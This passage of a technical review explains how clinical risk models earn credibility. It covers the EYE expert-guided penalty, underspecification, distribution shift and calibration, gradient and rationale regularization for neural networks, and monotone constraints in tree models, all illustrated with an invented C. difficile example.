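# Learning credible models: how a prediction earns trust when patients, hospitals and data change

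## What it means for a model to be credible

A clinical risk model is a formula that uses facts about a patient to estimate the probability of an outcome, such as an infection or a death in hospital. Doctors and nurses act on those probabilities, so they need good reason to trust them. A model is credible, roughly, when its users have such a reason, but researchers disagree about what provides it. Accuracy is the most obvious answer, but it isn't always enough, as a small invented case shows.

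Suppose a hospital wants to predict which inpatients will catch *Clostridium difficile*, a gut bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea and spreads on wards. The model has two yes-or-no inputs. The first is whether the patient has had a broad-spectrum antibiotic, an established risk factor because these drugs kill the gut bacteria that normally keep *C. difficile* in check. The second is an incidental pharmacy record, a "storage code B" box that is ticked on every order form for these antibiotics. In this hospital's data the two inputs always match, so they are perfectly correlated.

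The model multiplies each input (1 for yes, 0 for no) by a weight and adds the results to a starting value:

score = −3 + w₁ × antibiotic + w₂ × storage code

It then converts the score to a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). If 13% of the treated patients catch the infection and 5% of the others do, the two weights have to add up to 1.1, but the data don't determine how that total is split between them. *Learning Credible Models* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2018) makes the general point that when two inputs correlate perfectly, a linear model's error depends only on the sum of their weights. So all four of these models fit equally well.

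| Weight on antibiotic | Weight on storage code | Risk for a treated patient, box ticked | Risk for the same patient once the form drops the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0 | 13% | 13% |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 13% | 8% |
| 0 | 1.1 | 13% | 5% |
| 3.0 | −1.9 | 13% | 50% |

All four models in the table score the same on every measure of accuracy at this hospital, but a new order form would make the other three unreliable without affecting the model in the top row. Researchers call this underspecification, which means that one training procedure can return many models that score equally on the available data but behave differently elsewhere.

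### Records, training data and held-out data

Most clinical models are built from electronic health records, in which staff log diagnoses, drugs, test results and movements between wards. Nobody designs these records as experiments. Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, stress that each entry reflects a decision to collect it, based on the patient's condition and what staff thought they needed to know. A missing entry can therefore be informative. For example, the absence of a blood test may mean that staff weren't worried about the patient.

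Patient records also contain many variables. For a real *C. difficile* model, Wang and colleagues extracted 4,739 yes-or-no variables covering medications, procedures, hospital locations and so on, with separate variables to mark measurements that staff had not taken. A list that long is bound to contain many near-duplicates, though exact copies like the storage code are rare. For example, a drug often appears with the disease it treats, and a ward with its usual kind of patient.

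To build a model, a researcher splits the records. A computer searches the training data for the weights that give the smallest error. The held-out data, or test set, is kept out of this search so that the researcher can measure performance on unfamiliar patients. Researchers often set aside a third portion, the validation set, for choosing settings. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* (2025), for example, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues split each year of a hospital database into 80% for training and 20% for testing, then kept 30% of the training portion for validation.

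A held-out set can reveal that a model has memorised its training patients, but not that it relies on the storage code, because the pharmacy ticked the same box for the held-out patients. More records from the same hospital wouldn't help. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, distinguishes this internal check from two more demanding ones: temporal validation, on patients from a later period in the same health system, and external validation, on patients from another institution. Either could expose the bad rows of the table, but only if the order form differs in the later period or at the other institution.

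### Features, weights and penalties

The inputs to a model are its features. A linear model gives each feature one weight and computes its prediction from the weighted sum. With thousands of features and limited data, training will produce weights that fit chance patterns in the data. Researchers counter this with a regularization penalty, a term added to the training objective that penalizes some sets of weights more than others.

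The two penalties that matter most here are LASSO, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights, |w₁| + |w₂| + …, and ridge, which penalises half the sum of their squares. A setting, λ, controls how heavily the penalty counts against accuracy. In his doctoral dissertation, *Using Expert Interpretation and Reasoning to Guide Model Selection in Machine Learning*, Wang (2022) describes what each does in the simplest case, a least-squares model with uncorrelated features. With features on a standard scale, LASSO subtracts λ from the size of every weight and stops at zero, while ridge divides every weight by 1 + λ. For example, if the unpenalised weights are 1.1 and 0.2 and λ = 0.3, LASSO returns 0.8 and 0, while ridge returns about 0.85 and 0.15. LASSO therefore drops some features altogether, a property known as sparsity, and ridge keeps them all at reduced strength.

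Ridge and LASSO also treat correlated features differently. Both penalties are higher for the fourth model in the table, with weights of 3.0 and −1.9, than for the other three. Among those three, the ridge penalty is lowest for the even split, at 0.55² + 0.55² = 0.605, compared with 1.21 for putting everything on one feature. The LASSO penalty is 1.1 for all three, so it doesn't distinguish between the antibiotic and the storage code.

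Real data would break the tie, though for poor reasons. Suppose nurses enter a few antibiotic doses late, but the pharmacy form is always on time. The storage code then tracks infection slightly better than the antibiotic field, and LASSO can put all the weight on the code.

### Ranking patients and getting the probability right

The usual score for a risk model is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who caught the infection than to a randomly chosen one who didn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

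The AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so it doesn't measure whether the probabilities are right. Halving every prediction would leave the AUC unchanged but worsen calibration, which is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 13 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 13% will catch the infection.

Kopanitsa puts calibration first among performance measures because hospitals often act when a risk crosses a threshold. If a ward isolates everyone above 10%, halving the predictions moves a patient from 13% to 6.5%, so that patient is not isolated, even though the AUC is unchanged. Researchers commonly summarise calibration with the intercept and slope from a regression of real outcomes on the model's scores. An intercept away from 0 means the predictions are too high or too low overall. A slope below 1 means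 they are too extreme, with the high risks too high and the low ones too low.

The four models in the table have the same AUC and calibration as long as the pharmacy form doesn't change.

### When the data change

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The joint distribution p(x, y) of features x and outcome y factors into p(x), the distribution of patients' recorded features, and p(y | x), the chance of the outcome for patients with given features. A shift can change either factor.

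When the patients change, p(x) changes, which is called covariate shift. For example, a hospital may start to receive older people or more transfers from nursing homes. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, a study of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals, lists demographics, hospital type and admission source among the things that varied.

Concept shift is a change in p(y | x), the relation between inputs and outcome. For example, a more aggressive strain of *C. difficile* would raise the risk that follows the same antibiotic. The overall frequency of the outcome, p(y), can also change, which Fernández-Narro and colleagues treat separately as prior probability shift.

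Changes in recording practice are harder to classify, because the patients and the disease may be the same but recorded differently. In the database that Fernández-Narro and colleagues used, diagnoses follow one edition of the international catalogue of disease codes until 2015 and the next edition from 2016, when the catalogue grew from about 13,000 codes to 68,000. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence*, a review, also lists coding conventions and documentation habits among the causes of trouble for models built on health records. The differences can be less dramatic. Jeanselme and colleagues compare intensive-care patients who arrive on weekdays with those who arrive at weekends, when the pattern of laboratory tests is different.

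The new pharmacy form belongs in this last group, and its textbook label depends on the model. For a model that uses both the antibiotic and the code, it is a covariate shift, because the combination "antibiotic yes, code no" never occurred in training and is now common. For a model that uses only the code, it is a concept shift, because patients without the code used to have a 5% risk and that group now includes treated patients. The storage code is what Wang's dissertation calls a shortcut, an input that predicts the outcome in the training data but fails when conditions change.

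### Readable reasons and believable reasons

A model is interpretable if a person can read the reasons for its predictions. For linear models the usual criterion is sparsity, since a clinician can take in ten non-zero weights but not four thousand. By that standard the model with all its weight on the storage code is as interpretable as possible, because the only reason for a high prediction is that somebody ticked box B.

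A model is credible when the reasons behind its predictions deserve belief, not merely when people can read them. As Wang and colleagues wrote, "interpretability does not imply credibility". LASSO produces a readable model, but when features are correlated, whether its reasons deserve belief is left to chance. Wang gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs in which all the dogs are indoors and all the wolves are outdoors. A simple linear model is as likely as a deep neural network to rely on the furniture, though the mistake is easier to find in the linear model.

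Finding such a flaw takes someone who knows the subject. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) describes a kind of trust, called intrinsic, that requires the user to understand how the model actually reached its answer and that process to match what the user already thinks good reasoning looks like. A small decision tree for a specialist task meets the first condition for almost anyone, but it can't meet the second for a lay reader, who has no expectations to compare it with. In the invented hospital, a pharmacist would spot the storage code at once, while a newly arrived data analyst might take it for something clinical.

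Jacovi and colleagues also distinguish warranted from unwarranted trust. Trust is warranted when the model's real ability to do its job causes it. If an attractive screen design causes it instead, the trust is unwarranted, even if the model happens to be good. To tell the two apart, they propose measuring users' trust, secretly making the model worse or better, and measuring trust again. Warranted trust should fall if the model got worse and rise if it got better.

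### Three views of what earns trust

On one view, a model earns trust if its reasons match, at least in part, what the field already knows and it predicts no worse than its rivals. Wang and colleagues gave this informal definition in 2018, and "credible model" on its own will have that meaning here. They want the model to follow established knowledge only where the data support it. They also gave a formal definition for linear models and a penalty called EYE, which steers weight towards the features that experts have marked as important.

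On a rival view, a model earns trust by passing tests that resemble the conditions of its use, whatever its internal reasons are. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes this view in its draft guidance for drug companies, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), whose recommendations are not binding. The guidance defines credibility as trust, established by collecting evidence, in a model's performance for a particular use. The definition does not include expert approval of the model's reasons. Jacovi and colleagues, who regard both routes to trust as legitimate, compare this one to trusting a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses, but they add that the test cases have to represent future cases.

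The remaining view focuses less on the model as a whole and more on each prediction. A prediction earns trust by coming with a statement of its uncertainty that anyone can check against what later happens. The familiar form is a calibrated probability. Researchers in conformal prediction, including Vladimir Vovk, favour a set of possible answers that contains the true one at a rate the user chooses. Jacovi and colleagues touch on the idea with the example of a model that is right only half the time, no better than a coin toss. Users can still have good reason to trust it on some cases if they can tell which ones it tends to get right.

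The views are compatible in principle, and a single model could satisfy all of them. They part on four questions of fact.

Wang and colleagues intend their credible models to agree with experts without losing accuracy, and to discard expert advice that the data contradict. But medical knowledge has gaps, and an odd-looking entry sometimes carries real information. Box B, for example, might mark the stronger formulation of the drug.

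Wang and colleagues suggest that agreement with experts may help a model keep working under distribution shift, since a risk factor with a biological basis should carry over to new settings better than a quirk of one pharmacy. For anyone who judges credibility by testing, this is a hypothesis that can be confirmed only at new hospitals. The data fields that record antibiotics also change meaning.

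A model's uncertainty estimates may not hold at a new hospital. A predicted risk of 13% may be accurate where the model was developed but badly wrong elsewhere. Conformal prediction has a similar problem, because its standard guarantee assumes that future patients resemble those used to calibrate it.

Clinicians may not recognise the more credible model or rely on it. Jacovi and colleagues argue that trust doesn't always match trustworthiness. People may misuse a tool because they trust it more than it deserves, or leave a good tool unused because they don't trust it.

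## The view that a credible model gives the reasons experts would give

When several models fit hospital records equally well, the one a hospital gets from LASSO can depend on which algorithm the software uses. In *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*, Tibshirani (2012) proved that all LASSO solutions to the same problem make the same predictions and have the same total absolute weight, but they may select different features. In one example with ten features, one algorithm returned a model with four non-zero weights and another returned a model with three. This almost never happens with continuous features, such as blood pressure, but it can occur with discrete ones, such as the yes-or-no variables that Wang and colleagues used for *C. difficile*.

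They argued in 2018 that expert knowledge is a better way to choose between models. If the candidates are equally accurate, a hospital loses no accuracy by picking the one that relies on established risk factors. Experts also know things that can't be learned from the records. Wang's dissertation mentions causal knowledge from experiments and experience of the settings where the model will be used.

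Wang and colleagues also expect doctors to adopt such a model more readily. They cite research showing that physicians like decision trees because the trees are readable, and reason that physicians would still be wary of a readable model whose reasons conflict with medical knowledge. That is plausible, but they didn't test it on clinicians.

Their proposal lets the data overrule the experts' list of features. They criticise an earlier method, by Sun and colleagues, for treating the experts as infallible, since it always keeps the experts' features and lets the data choose only the additions. Their approach also makes conflicts useful, because if an established risk factor ends up with little weight, somebody can find out why. They concede that any definition of credibility is subjective and call theirs a first attempt.

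### The definition for linear models

Experts mark some of the features as important, and these are the known features. A linear model is credible if it meets two conditions:

1. Within a group of correlated features that are relevant to the outcome, the weights on the known features are dense (mostly non-zero) and the weights on the others are sparse (mostly zero).
2. The model performs comparably to models trained with other regularization penalties.

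Suppose the invented hospital has two antibiotic fields, one for doses ordered and one for doses given, and experts have marked both as known. The two fields correlate closely with each other and with the storage code. A credible model puts weight on both fields and none on the code, whereas LASSO might keep only one of the three. Wang and colleagues want both known features in the model because otherwise it can drop an established risk factor just because that factor correlates with another.

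The first condition covers only relevant features, those that help to predict the outcome. If no feature in a group helps, the model should drop them all, including the known ones. The definition also lets an unfamiliar feature keep its weight if it carries information of its own and correlates with nothing on the experts' list.

The definition sets no minimum correlation for a group, although features in real records correlate to varying degrees. It also leaves "comparably" vague, but in their experiments Wang and colleagues required that the credible model's AUC show no statistically significant difference from that of the best linear model trained with another penalty.

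### A first attempt that fails

One way to meet the definition would be to delete, before training, every unknown feature that correlates strongly with a known one. Wang's dissertation explains that this filter would treat two unknown features alike if they correlated equally with the antibiotic field, even if only one of them added information about infection. A penalty can distinguish them because it acts during training, when the computer also measures how much each feature improves the predictions.

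LASSO's absolute values produce zeros, and ridge's squares spread weight evenly, so it seems natural to use squares for the known features and absolute values for the others. Let *a* be the sum of the absolute weights on unknown features (their l1 norm), and let *b* be the square root of the sum of squared weights on known features (their l2 norm). The naive penalty is then

q = (1 − β)b² + 2βa

where β, a number between 0 and 1, sets the relative cost of the two parts.

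Suppose two features are exact copies, one known and one not, with weights k and u. As with the antibiotic and the storage code, the data determine only the sum k + u, so the penalty alone determines how that sum is split between them.

With β = 0.5 the penalty is 0.5k² + u, where k is the weight on the known feature and u is the weight on its unknown copy. Increasing u raises the penalty at a constant rate of 1, while increasing k raises it at a rate of k. The penalty is therefore smallest when the first unit of weight goes on the known feature and the rest goes on the copy. If the weights must sum to 10, the split (1, 9) gives a penalty of 9.5, while putting everything on the known feature gives 50. For other values of β, the weight on the known feature stops growing at β/(1 − β), however large the sum is.

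A developer would find this hard to predict, because the sum depends on λ, the overall strength of the penalty. Weakening the penalty lets the weights grow, and the extra weight goes to the feature that experts did not mark. Wang's dissertation reports a small simulation with two identical columns of 100 values, one of them marked as known. With β = 0.6, the known column had the larger weight when λ was 0.1 or 0.05, but the unknown column did at every tested λ of 0.01 or less.

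Raising β increases the ceiling to 4 at β = 0.8 and 9 at β = 0.9. But it also nearly removes the penalty on known features, which pulls the model towards them whether or not the data support this. At β = 1 and λ = 0.05 in the same simulation, accuracy was 88%, compared with 96% for the penalty Wang and colleagues proposed instead.

### Building the EYE penalty

The remedy is easiest to see on a graph with the known weight k on the horizontal axis and the unknown weight u on the vertical axis. All the splits with the same sum lie on a straight line with slope −1. A level curve joins the points that have the same penalty. The split with the smallest penalty is the point where the line just touches a level curve.

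The naive penalty's level curves are arcs that meet the horizontal axis at a corner. Small arcs are shallow there, so the line touches them at the corner, where all the weight is on the known feature. Large arcs are steep at the corner, so the line touches them higher up, where the unknown feature gets some of the weight. One arc in between has a slope of exactly −1 at the corner. Wang and colleagues kept that arc and used scaled copies of it as the level curves for every other penalty value. Scaling a curve doesn't change its slopes, so the point on the line with the lowest penalty is always at the corner.

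Finding the arc takes a little calculus. On the level curve (1 − β)k² + 2βu = c, the slope is −(1 − β)k/β, which equals −1 when k = β/(1 − β). For that point to be the corner, where u = 0, c has to be β²/(1 − β). With β = 0.5 the curve simplifies to

k² + 2u = 1

and its corner is at (1, 0).

The penalty for any set of weights is the factor t by which this curve has to grow to pass through them. With many features, b takes the place of k and a takes the place of u. Dividing the weights by t puts them back on the original curve, so (b/t)² + 2a/t = 1. Multiplying by t² gives t² − 2at − b² = 0, and the positive solution is the EYE penalty:

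eye = a + √(a² + b²)

The table compares the costs of different splits between two identical features.

| Weights (known, unknown) | LASSO | Naive penalty, β = 0.5 | EYE |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1.5 | 2.41 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| (10, 0) | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| (1, 9) | 10 | 9.5 | 18.06 |
| (0, 10) | 10 | 10 | 20 |

LASSO gives every split of the weight the same penalty. EYE's penalty is smallest when the known feature has all the weight, whether the weights sum to 2 or 10. EYE also gives different penalties to the four equally accurate models of the invented hospital: 1.1 for the one with all its weight on the antibiotic, 1.33 for the even split, 2.2 for the one that relies on the storage code, and 5.45 for the one with weights of 3.0 and −1.9.

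A shallower slope at the corner would have favoured the known copy more strongly. Wang and colleagues chose −1, the steepest slope that still favours it, to keep the bias towards the experts' list as small as they could. The preference is mild near the corner, where going from (2, 0) to (1.9, 0.1) raises the penalty only from 2 to about 2.003. If late entries make the storage code a slightly better predictor than the antibiotic field, some weight will move to the code. The penalty rises faster as more weight moves. The first half of the move from (2, 0) to (0, 2) adds 0.41, and the second half adds 1.59.

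### Properties and proofs

EYE is a norm, so it behaves like a length. It is zero only when all the weights are zero, and doubling every weight doubles it, because a and b both double. It also satisfies the triangle inequality, which means the penalty on the sum of two sets of weights is never more than the sum of their penalties. This holds because a and b each satisfy the inequality, and √(a² + b²) is the length of an arrow with sides a and b. Every norm is convex, so if the loss is convex too, training can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the best solution.

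The formula has no β. Changing β only scales the curve k² + 2u = 1 by a factor of β/(1 − β), and changing λ does the same. A developer therefore has one setting to search over instead of two, which with ten candidate values for each means training ten models rather than a hundred.

Two familiar penalties are special cases of the formula. If experts mark no features, b is 0 and the formula gives 2a, which is LASSO with λ doubled. If they mark every feature, a is 0 and only the l2 norm is left, which is the ridge penalty without the squaring. Wang and colleagues also allow partial marks. Giving two features a mark of 0.5 each produces level curves shaped like those of the elastic net, a standard mixture of LASSO and ridge.

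If an unknown feature is an exact copy of a known one, EYE sets the unknown feature's weight to zero. Suppose a trained model gives the unknown feature a non-zero weight u. Moving all of that weight to the known feature doesn't change the predictions, so the loss stays the same. Removing u from the unknown feature lowers a by |u| and also reduces the square-root term, so the penalty falls by more than |u|. Adding u to the known feature increases the square-root term by at most |u|, by the triangle inequality. The move therefore lowers the penalty, so the original model can't have been the best one.

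Two known features that are exact copies get equal weights, because averaging unequal weights doesn't change the predictions but lowers the sum of squares. For example, the EYE penalty is 2 for weights (2, 0) and 1.41 for (1, 1). With two unknown copies, EYE acts like LASSO, and the penalty is the same however the total weight is split between them, as long as the signs match. In that case the penalty doesn't enforce the sparse weights that the definition requires.

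Most correlated features are not exact copies. For two known features with correlation ρ and weights wᵢ and wⱼ of the same sign, Wang and colleagues proved that

|wᵢ − wⱼ| / Z ≤ √(2(1 − ρ)) × ‖y‖ / (nλ)

Here Z is √(a² + b²), n is the number of observations and ‖y‖ is the length of the vector of outcomes, the square root of their summed squares. The training objective is half the squared error plus nλ times the penalty. At the optimum, the product of each known weight's column of data with the model's errors equals nλw/Z. Subtracting this equation for weight j from the one for weight i shows that nλ(wᵢ − wⱼ)/Z equals the product of the errors with the difference between the two columns. That product can't exceed the length of the errors times the length of the difference. The length of the errors is at most ‖y‖, since a model with all its weights at zero would have errors of exactly y, and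 the difference between the columns has length √(2(1 − ρ)).

This last step requires each column to have length 1. Wang and colleagues specify unit variance instead, which would make the right-hand side larger by a factor of √n. When the weights have the same sign, the left side never exceeds 1, so even the correct bound is informative only if the right side is below 1. For example, if nλ is half of ‖y‖, the correlation has to exceed 0.875 for the bound to be informative.

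The proof that the known feature wins applies only when the unknown feature is an exact copy of it. The most important comparison is with an unknown feature that is imperfectly correlated with the known one. In that case, the theorem's general version adds a term of at least 1 to the right-hand side, so it rules nothing out, and the evidence comes from simulations.

The weights also have a formula when the features are uncorrelated and their columns again have length 1. An unknown feature's weight moves towards zero by nλ(1 + a/Z), which is between one and two times nλ because a/Z lies between 0 and 1. It stops if it reaches zero, as under LASSO. A known feature's weight is divided by 1 + nλ/Z, much as under ridge, and never reaches exactly zero unless all the weights do or it was already zero before shrinking.

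The earlier example, in which LASSO cut weights of 1.1 and 0.2 to 0.8 and 0, shows the bias this introduces. If the strong feature is unknown and the weak one is known, EYE with the same nλ of 0.3 returns about 0.51 and 0.13. The strong feature loses more than half its weight even though it isn't a proxy for any known feature. The weak one stays in the model, although by definition a credible model discards known features that turn out to be irrelevant.

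Wang and colleagues state their results on copies, their bound and their formula for uncorrelated features only for least-squares regression, which minimises squared error. Their clinical models predict a yes-or-no outcome and minimise the logistic loss instead. The arguments about copies still apply, because they rely only on two models making identical predictions. The bound and the formula depend on squared error, so they are only a guide for the clinical models.

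### Scoring credibility

Wang and colleagues measured how well a model satisfies the first condition in simulations where they knew which features formed a group. Within each group, they scaled the absolute values of the learned weights to add up to 1, did the same with the experts' marks, and compared the two sets of shares using the symmetric KL divergence. For learned shares p and target shares r, this is half the sum of (p − r) × ln(p/r) over the features in the group. It is 0 when the shares match and grows as they diverge.

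Exact zeros can make the score infinite, so the calculation has to use small numbers instead. If the target is 98% of the weight on the antibiotic and 2% on the storage code, an even split scores 0.93 and the reverse split scores 3.74. For a group with no known features, Wang and colleagues set a target that put all the weight on whichever single feature gave the lowest score. They looked only at how weight was divided within a group, so a model can score well while giving the whole group almost no weight, which suits a definition of credibility that allows for experts being wrong.

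Real records don't come with labelled groups, so a different score, average precision, was used there. All the features are ranked by absolute weight, and for each known feature, the score includes the fraction of features at or above its rank that are known. Average precision is the mean of these fractions. If two of five features are known, ranks 1 and 3 give (1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83, while ranks 4 and 5 give (1/4 + 2/5)/2 = 0.33. In the *C. difficile* data, 264 of the 4,739 features were known, so a random order would score about 0.06.

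The EYE penalty uses the experts' list of known features during training, and average precision then measures how well the model agrees with the same list. A high score therefore shows that the penalty worked as designed, but not that the list is right or that a doctor would find the model believable. Wang and colleagues point out that a model restricted to the known features automatically scores a perfect 1. Comparisons with LASSO are lopsided because LASSO never uses the list. Weighted versions of LASSO and ridge are fairer comparisons because Wang and colleagues also set them up to penalise unknown features more heavily.

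The score also departs from the definition, because a model that drops an irrelevant risk factor gets a lower average precision, even though the definition requires dropping it.

Neither score depends on the sign of a weight. Suppose a model gives the two antibiotic fields, ordered and given, weights of 3.0 and −1.9. Its symmetric KL divergence is 0.03, which is nearly perfect, yet one of its reasons is that receiving antibiotics lowers the risk of infection. An infectious-disease doctor would object to that. The EYE penalty would discourage these weights because it favours equal ones, but a model trained another way could get this score.

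### Who writes the list

All of this depends on which variables the experts mark. For *C. difficile*, infectious-disease specialists drew up the list from published studies. For a second task, predicting deaths in intensive care, Wang and colleagues used the 15 variables of an existing severity score and added age.

Few prediction tasks have such a list ready, and Mani, Maasoumy and colleagues (2019) argue in *Expert-guided Regularization via Distance Metric Learning* that asking an expert to pick the important features out of thousands is impractical. They propose asking the expert whether pairs of cases are similar instead. From the answers, an algorithm learns feature importances that place similar pairs close together. A ridge-style penalty then divides each squared weight by its feature's importance, so the model is penalized less for putting weight on important features.

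They tested a version with absolute weights in place of squares, using a simulated expert and 100 training cases. With many features, it predicted better than an untuned LASSO when the expert's importance estimates were accurate or slightly noisy. It did worse than LASSO when the estimates were random.

More recently, researchers have tried replacing the expert with a large language model. *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection* (Skinner, Guo and Li, 2026) has the language model grade each feature's relevance on a short scale without seeing any patient data. An earlier method, LLM-Lasso, divides each feature's LASSO penalty by its grade raised to a power η, so a larger η gives the grades more influence. Skinner and colleagues simulated data with 1,000 features, 20 of which mattered, and varied the quality of the grades. With poor grades, LLM-Lasso's errors in the weights were up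 to 1.64 times those of plain LASSO, even though tuning could have set η to zero and ignored the grades.

Their method uses the grades to set the prior probability that a feature belongs in the model. It starts with a 50% probability that η is zero and updates that probability using the data. With random grades, it did about as well as the same method without grades, and with accurate grades it did much better. On hospital data about acute kidney injury, it improved prediction and selected clinically relevant features that the standard methods missed.

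EYE has no such switch. The experts' list influences the weights whenever λ is above zero, and the data can only counteract that influence.

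## Training neural networks and tree models on expert reasons

The EYE penalty needs a model with one weight per feature, which neural networks and models built from decision trees don't have. A neural network passes its inputs through several layers of weighted sums with a nonlinear step after each, so the same antibiotic can raise one patient's predicted risk a lot and another's hardly at all. To bring expert knowledge into these models, researchers have constrained how steeply the output changes with an input, how much importance an explanation method assigns to each part of the input, or the direction in which a prediction may move.

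### Penalising the gradient

The gradient of a model's output with respect to an input is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used it to tell a network what to ignore. Their method starts from a table A with a row for each training example and a column for each input. An entry is 1 if the input should be irrelevant to that example and 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

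Σ −log p(right answer) + λ₁ Σ (A × g)² + λ₂ Σ θ²

The first sum is the usual prediction error, and the last is a ridge penalty on all the network's weights θ. The middle sum runs over every example and every input, and g is the gradient of the summed log-probabilities of all possible answers with respect to that input. An input that nobody has marked adds nothing to the middle sum, however steep its gradient.

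In a linear model, the gradient of the score with respect to an input is simply that input's weight, and it is the same for every patient. If experts mark the same inputs as irrelevant for all N patients, a penalty on the score's squared gradients becomes

λ₁ × N × (sum of the squared weights on the marked inputs)

This is a ridge penalty on those inputs alone. If a pharmacist marks the storage code in the invented hospital, the four equally accurate models have penalties of 0, 0.30, 1.21 and 3.61, leaving out the factor λ₁N. The model with all its weight on the antibiotic has the smallest penalty.

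Ross and colleagues penalised log-probabilities instead of scores because that worked best in practice. In a linear model with two possible outcomes, this choice multiplies each patient's share of the penalty by (1 − 2p)², where p is the predicted probability. This factor is 0.81 for a patient with a predicted risk of 5%, 0.55 at 13% and 0 at 50%.

Unlike EYE, which starts from the relevant features, this method starts from the irrelevant ones. Ross and colleagues considered rewarding large gradients on relevant inputs but decided against it, because nobody knows in advance how large the gradient should be. Even a relevant input should have a small gradient when the case is far from the boundary between two answers.

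They tested the method on data with planted shortcuts. One test added a small grey square to a corner of each image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. The network scored 99.6% in training and 55% on the test, compared with a test score of 96% for the same design on ordinary digits. Marking the squares as irrelevant raised the test score to the level for ordinary digits.

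The strength λ₁ is hard to set because validation data from the same source as the training data contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the error term and the gradient term are about the same size.

The experimenters knew where the shortcut was, but a hospital usually doesn't. For cases where the shortcut is unknown, they proposed training models in sequence, with each one having to avoid the inputs where the earlier models' gradients are largest. An expert can then choose among models that reach their answers in different ways. On the altered digits, the second model matched the ordinary test score.

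Results with little data are less encouraging. Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, trained 30 networks in each of several settings, and the gradient penalty rarely did better than training on labels alone. In one setting, the networks were trained on 50 drawings of foxes with triangular heads and cats with round ones, then tested on drawings of only the triangle or the circle. Average accuracy was 59% with labels alone and 62% with the gradient penalty. They think this is partly because the prediction error and the explanation penalty can push the network's weights in opposite directions and cancel out.

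Their own method reached 77% by alternating between the two aims. It first trains the whole network on the labels, then adjusts a single added layer so that the network's internal features for the full image resemble those for an image showing only the region an expert marked. Both results can be right, because these tests measured learning from scarce data, while Ross and colleagues planted a misleading cue and marked it exactly.

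### Pulling attributions towards marked evidence

An attribution is a score for how much one part of the input contributed to a prediction. In *Learning Credible Deep Neural Networks with Rationale Regularization*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2019) introduced CREX, a method that trains networks on text so that their attributions would fall on the words people had marked as evidence, called the rationale. They call a network credible when its explanations agree with established knowledge, a looser definition than the 2018 one.

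CREX measures a word's attribution as the network's probability for an answer with the full text, minus its probability with the word removed. Deleting single words can leave ungrammatical text that the network handles oddly, so Du and colleagues delete short phrases that contain the word and average the results. In long documents they delete whole sentences.

Suppose a network predicts a 40% chance of infection from a nursing note. Deleting "started on broad-spectrum antibiotics", which an expert marked, lowers the prediction to 35%. Deleting "storage code B", which no expert marked, lowers it to 10%. The attributions are 0.05 and 0.30, so the prediction depends mostly on the code.

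For examples with marks, CREX adds two terms to the objective:

- The confident term is the sum of the absolute attributions on unmarked text, averaged over the possible answers. In the nursing note it is 0.30, and training lowers it by making the network less sensitive to the code.
- The uncertain term deals with a copy of the text from which all the marked evidence has been deleted. It rewards a large change in the probability of the right answer, and it rewards attributions that are spread evenly over the words that remain. If the patient did catch the infection, the change here is only 0.05, so the reward is small.

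Examples without marks get a sparsity term instead, which is the sum of the absolute attributions on all their words. It works like LASSO on attributions, pushing the network to base each answer on a few words without specifying which. The full objective is

prediction error + λ₁ × (confident term + β × uncertain term) + λ₂ × sparsity term

with each term averaged over the examples it applies to.

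The original experiments tested CREX on film and beer reviews, using three network designs that much larger language models have since replaced. CREX brought attributions closer to the marks and left accuracy on held-out reviews about the same. Du and colleagues also tested the networks trained on 1,500 film reviews on two other collections. CREX raised accuracy by 0.5 to 4.1 percentage points on one and by 0.9 to 2.5 on the other.

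A simpler method achieves part of that gain. Adding the marked passages to the training data as extra examples, without using attributions, raised the convolutional network from 74.3% to 76.5% on the first collection, where CREX reached 78.4%. For the self-attention network, adding the extra examples worked slightly better than CREX.

Marks on 500 reviews worked about as well as marks on all 1,500. With no marks, the sparsity term alone raised the convolutional network's accuracy on the two collections by 1.4 and 0.7 points. Missing marks did little harm, but when 10% of the marks were wrong, accuracy on the other collections fell significantly.

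### Fixing the direction of an effect

Often an expert can't say how much a feature should matter but is sure which way it should push. More courses of antibiotics should never lower the predicted risk of *C. difficile*, other things being equal. A monotone constraint builds this into the model. As XGBoost's *Monotonic Constraints*, a page of documentation for a widely used tree library, defines it, an increasing constraint on a feature requires that

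f(…, x, …) ≤ f(…, x′, …) whenever x ≤ x′

with every other feature held fixed. A decreasing constraint reverses the first inequality. The training objective is still the prediction error plus a penalty on complex trees, but the search covers only models that obey the constraint.

In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) surveyed clinicians about which features of a prostate cancer model should have such a constraint.

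A decision tree divides patients with a series of yes-or-no questions and gives each final group, or leaf, a value. Boosted trees are a long sequence of small trees whose values add up to the prediction, and each new tree corrects the errors of the sum so far. If no tree's value falls as a feature rises, the sum can't fall either, so the software only has to enforce the constraint inside each tree.

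In a hypothetical example, a single tree uses one feature, the number of antibiotic courses in the past year, and equal numbers of patients had 0, 1 and 2 courses. To keep the arithmetic simple, each leaf predicts the average infection rate of its group.

| Courses | Observed rate | Unconstrained tree | Constrained tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| 2 | 30% | 30% | 40% |

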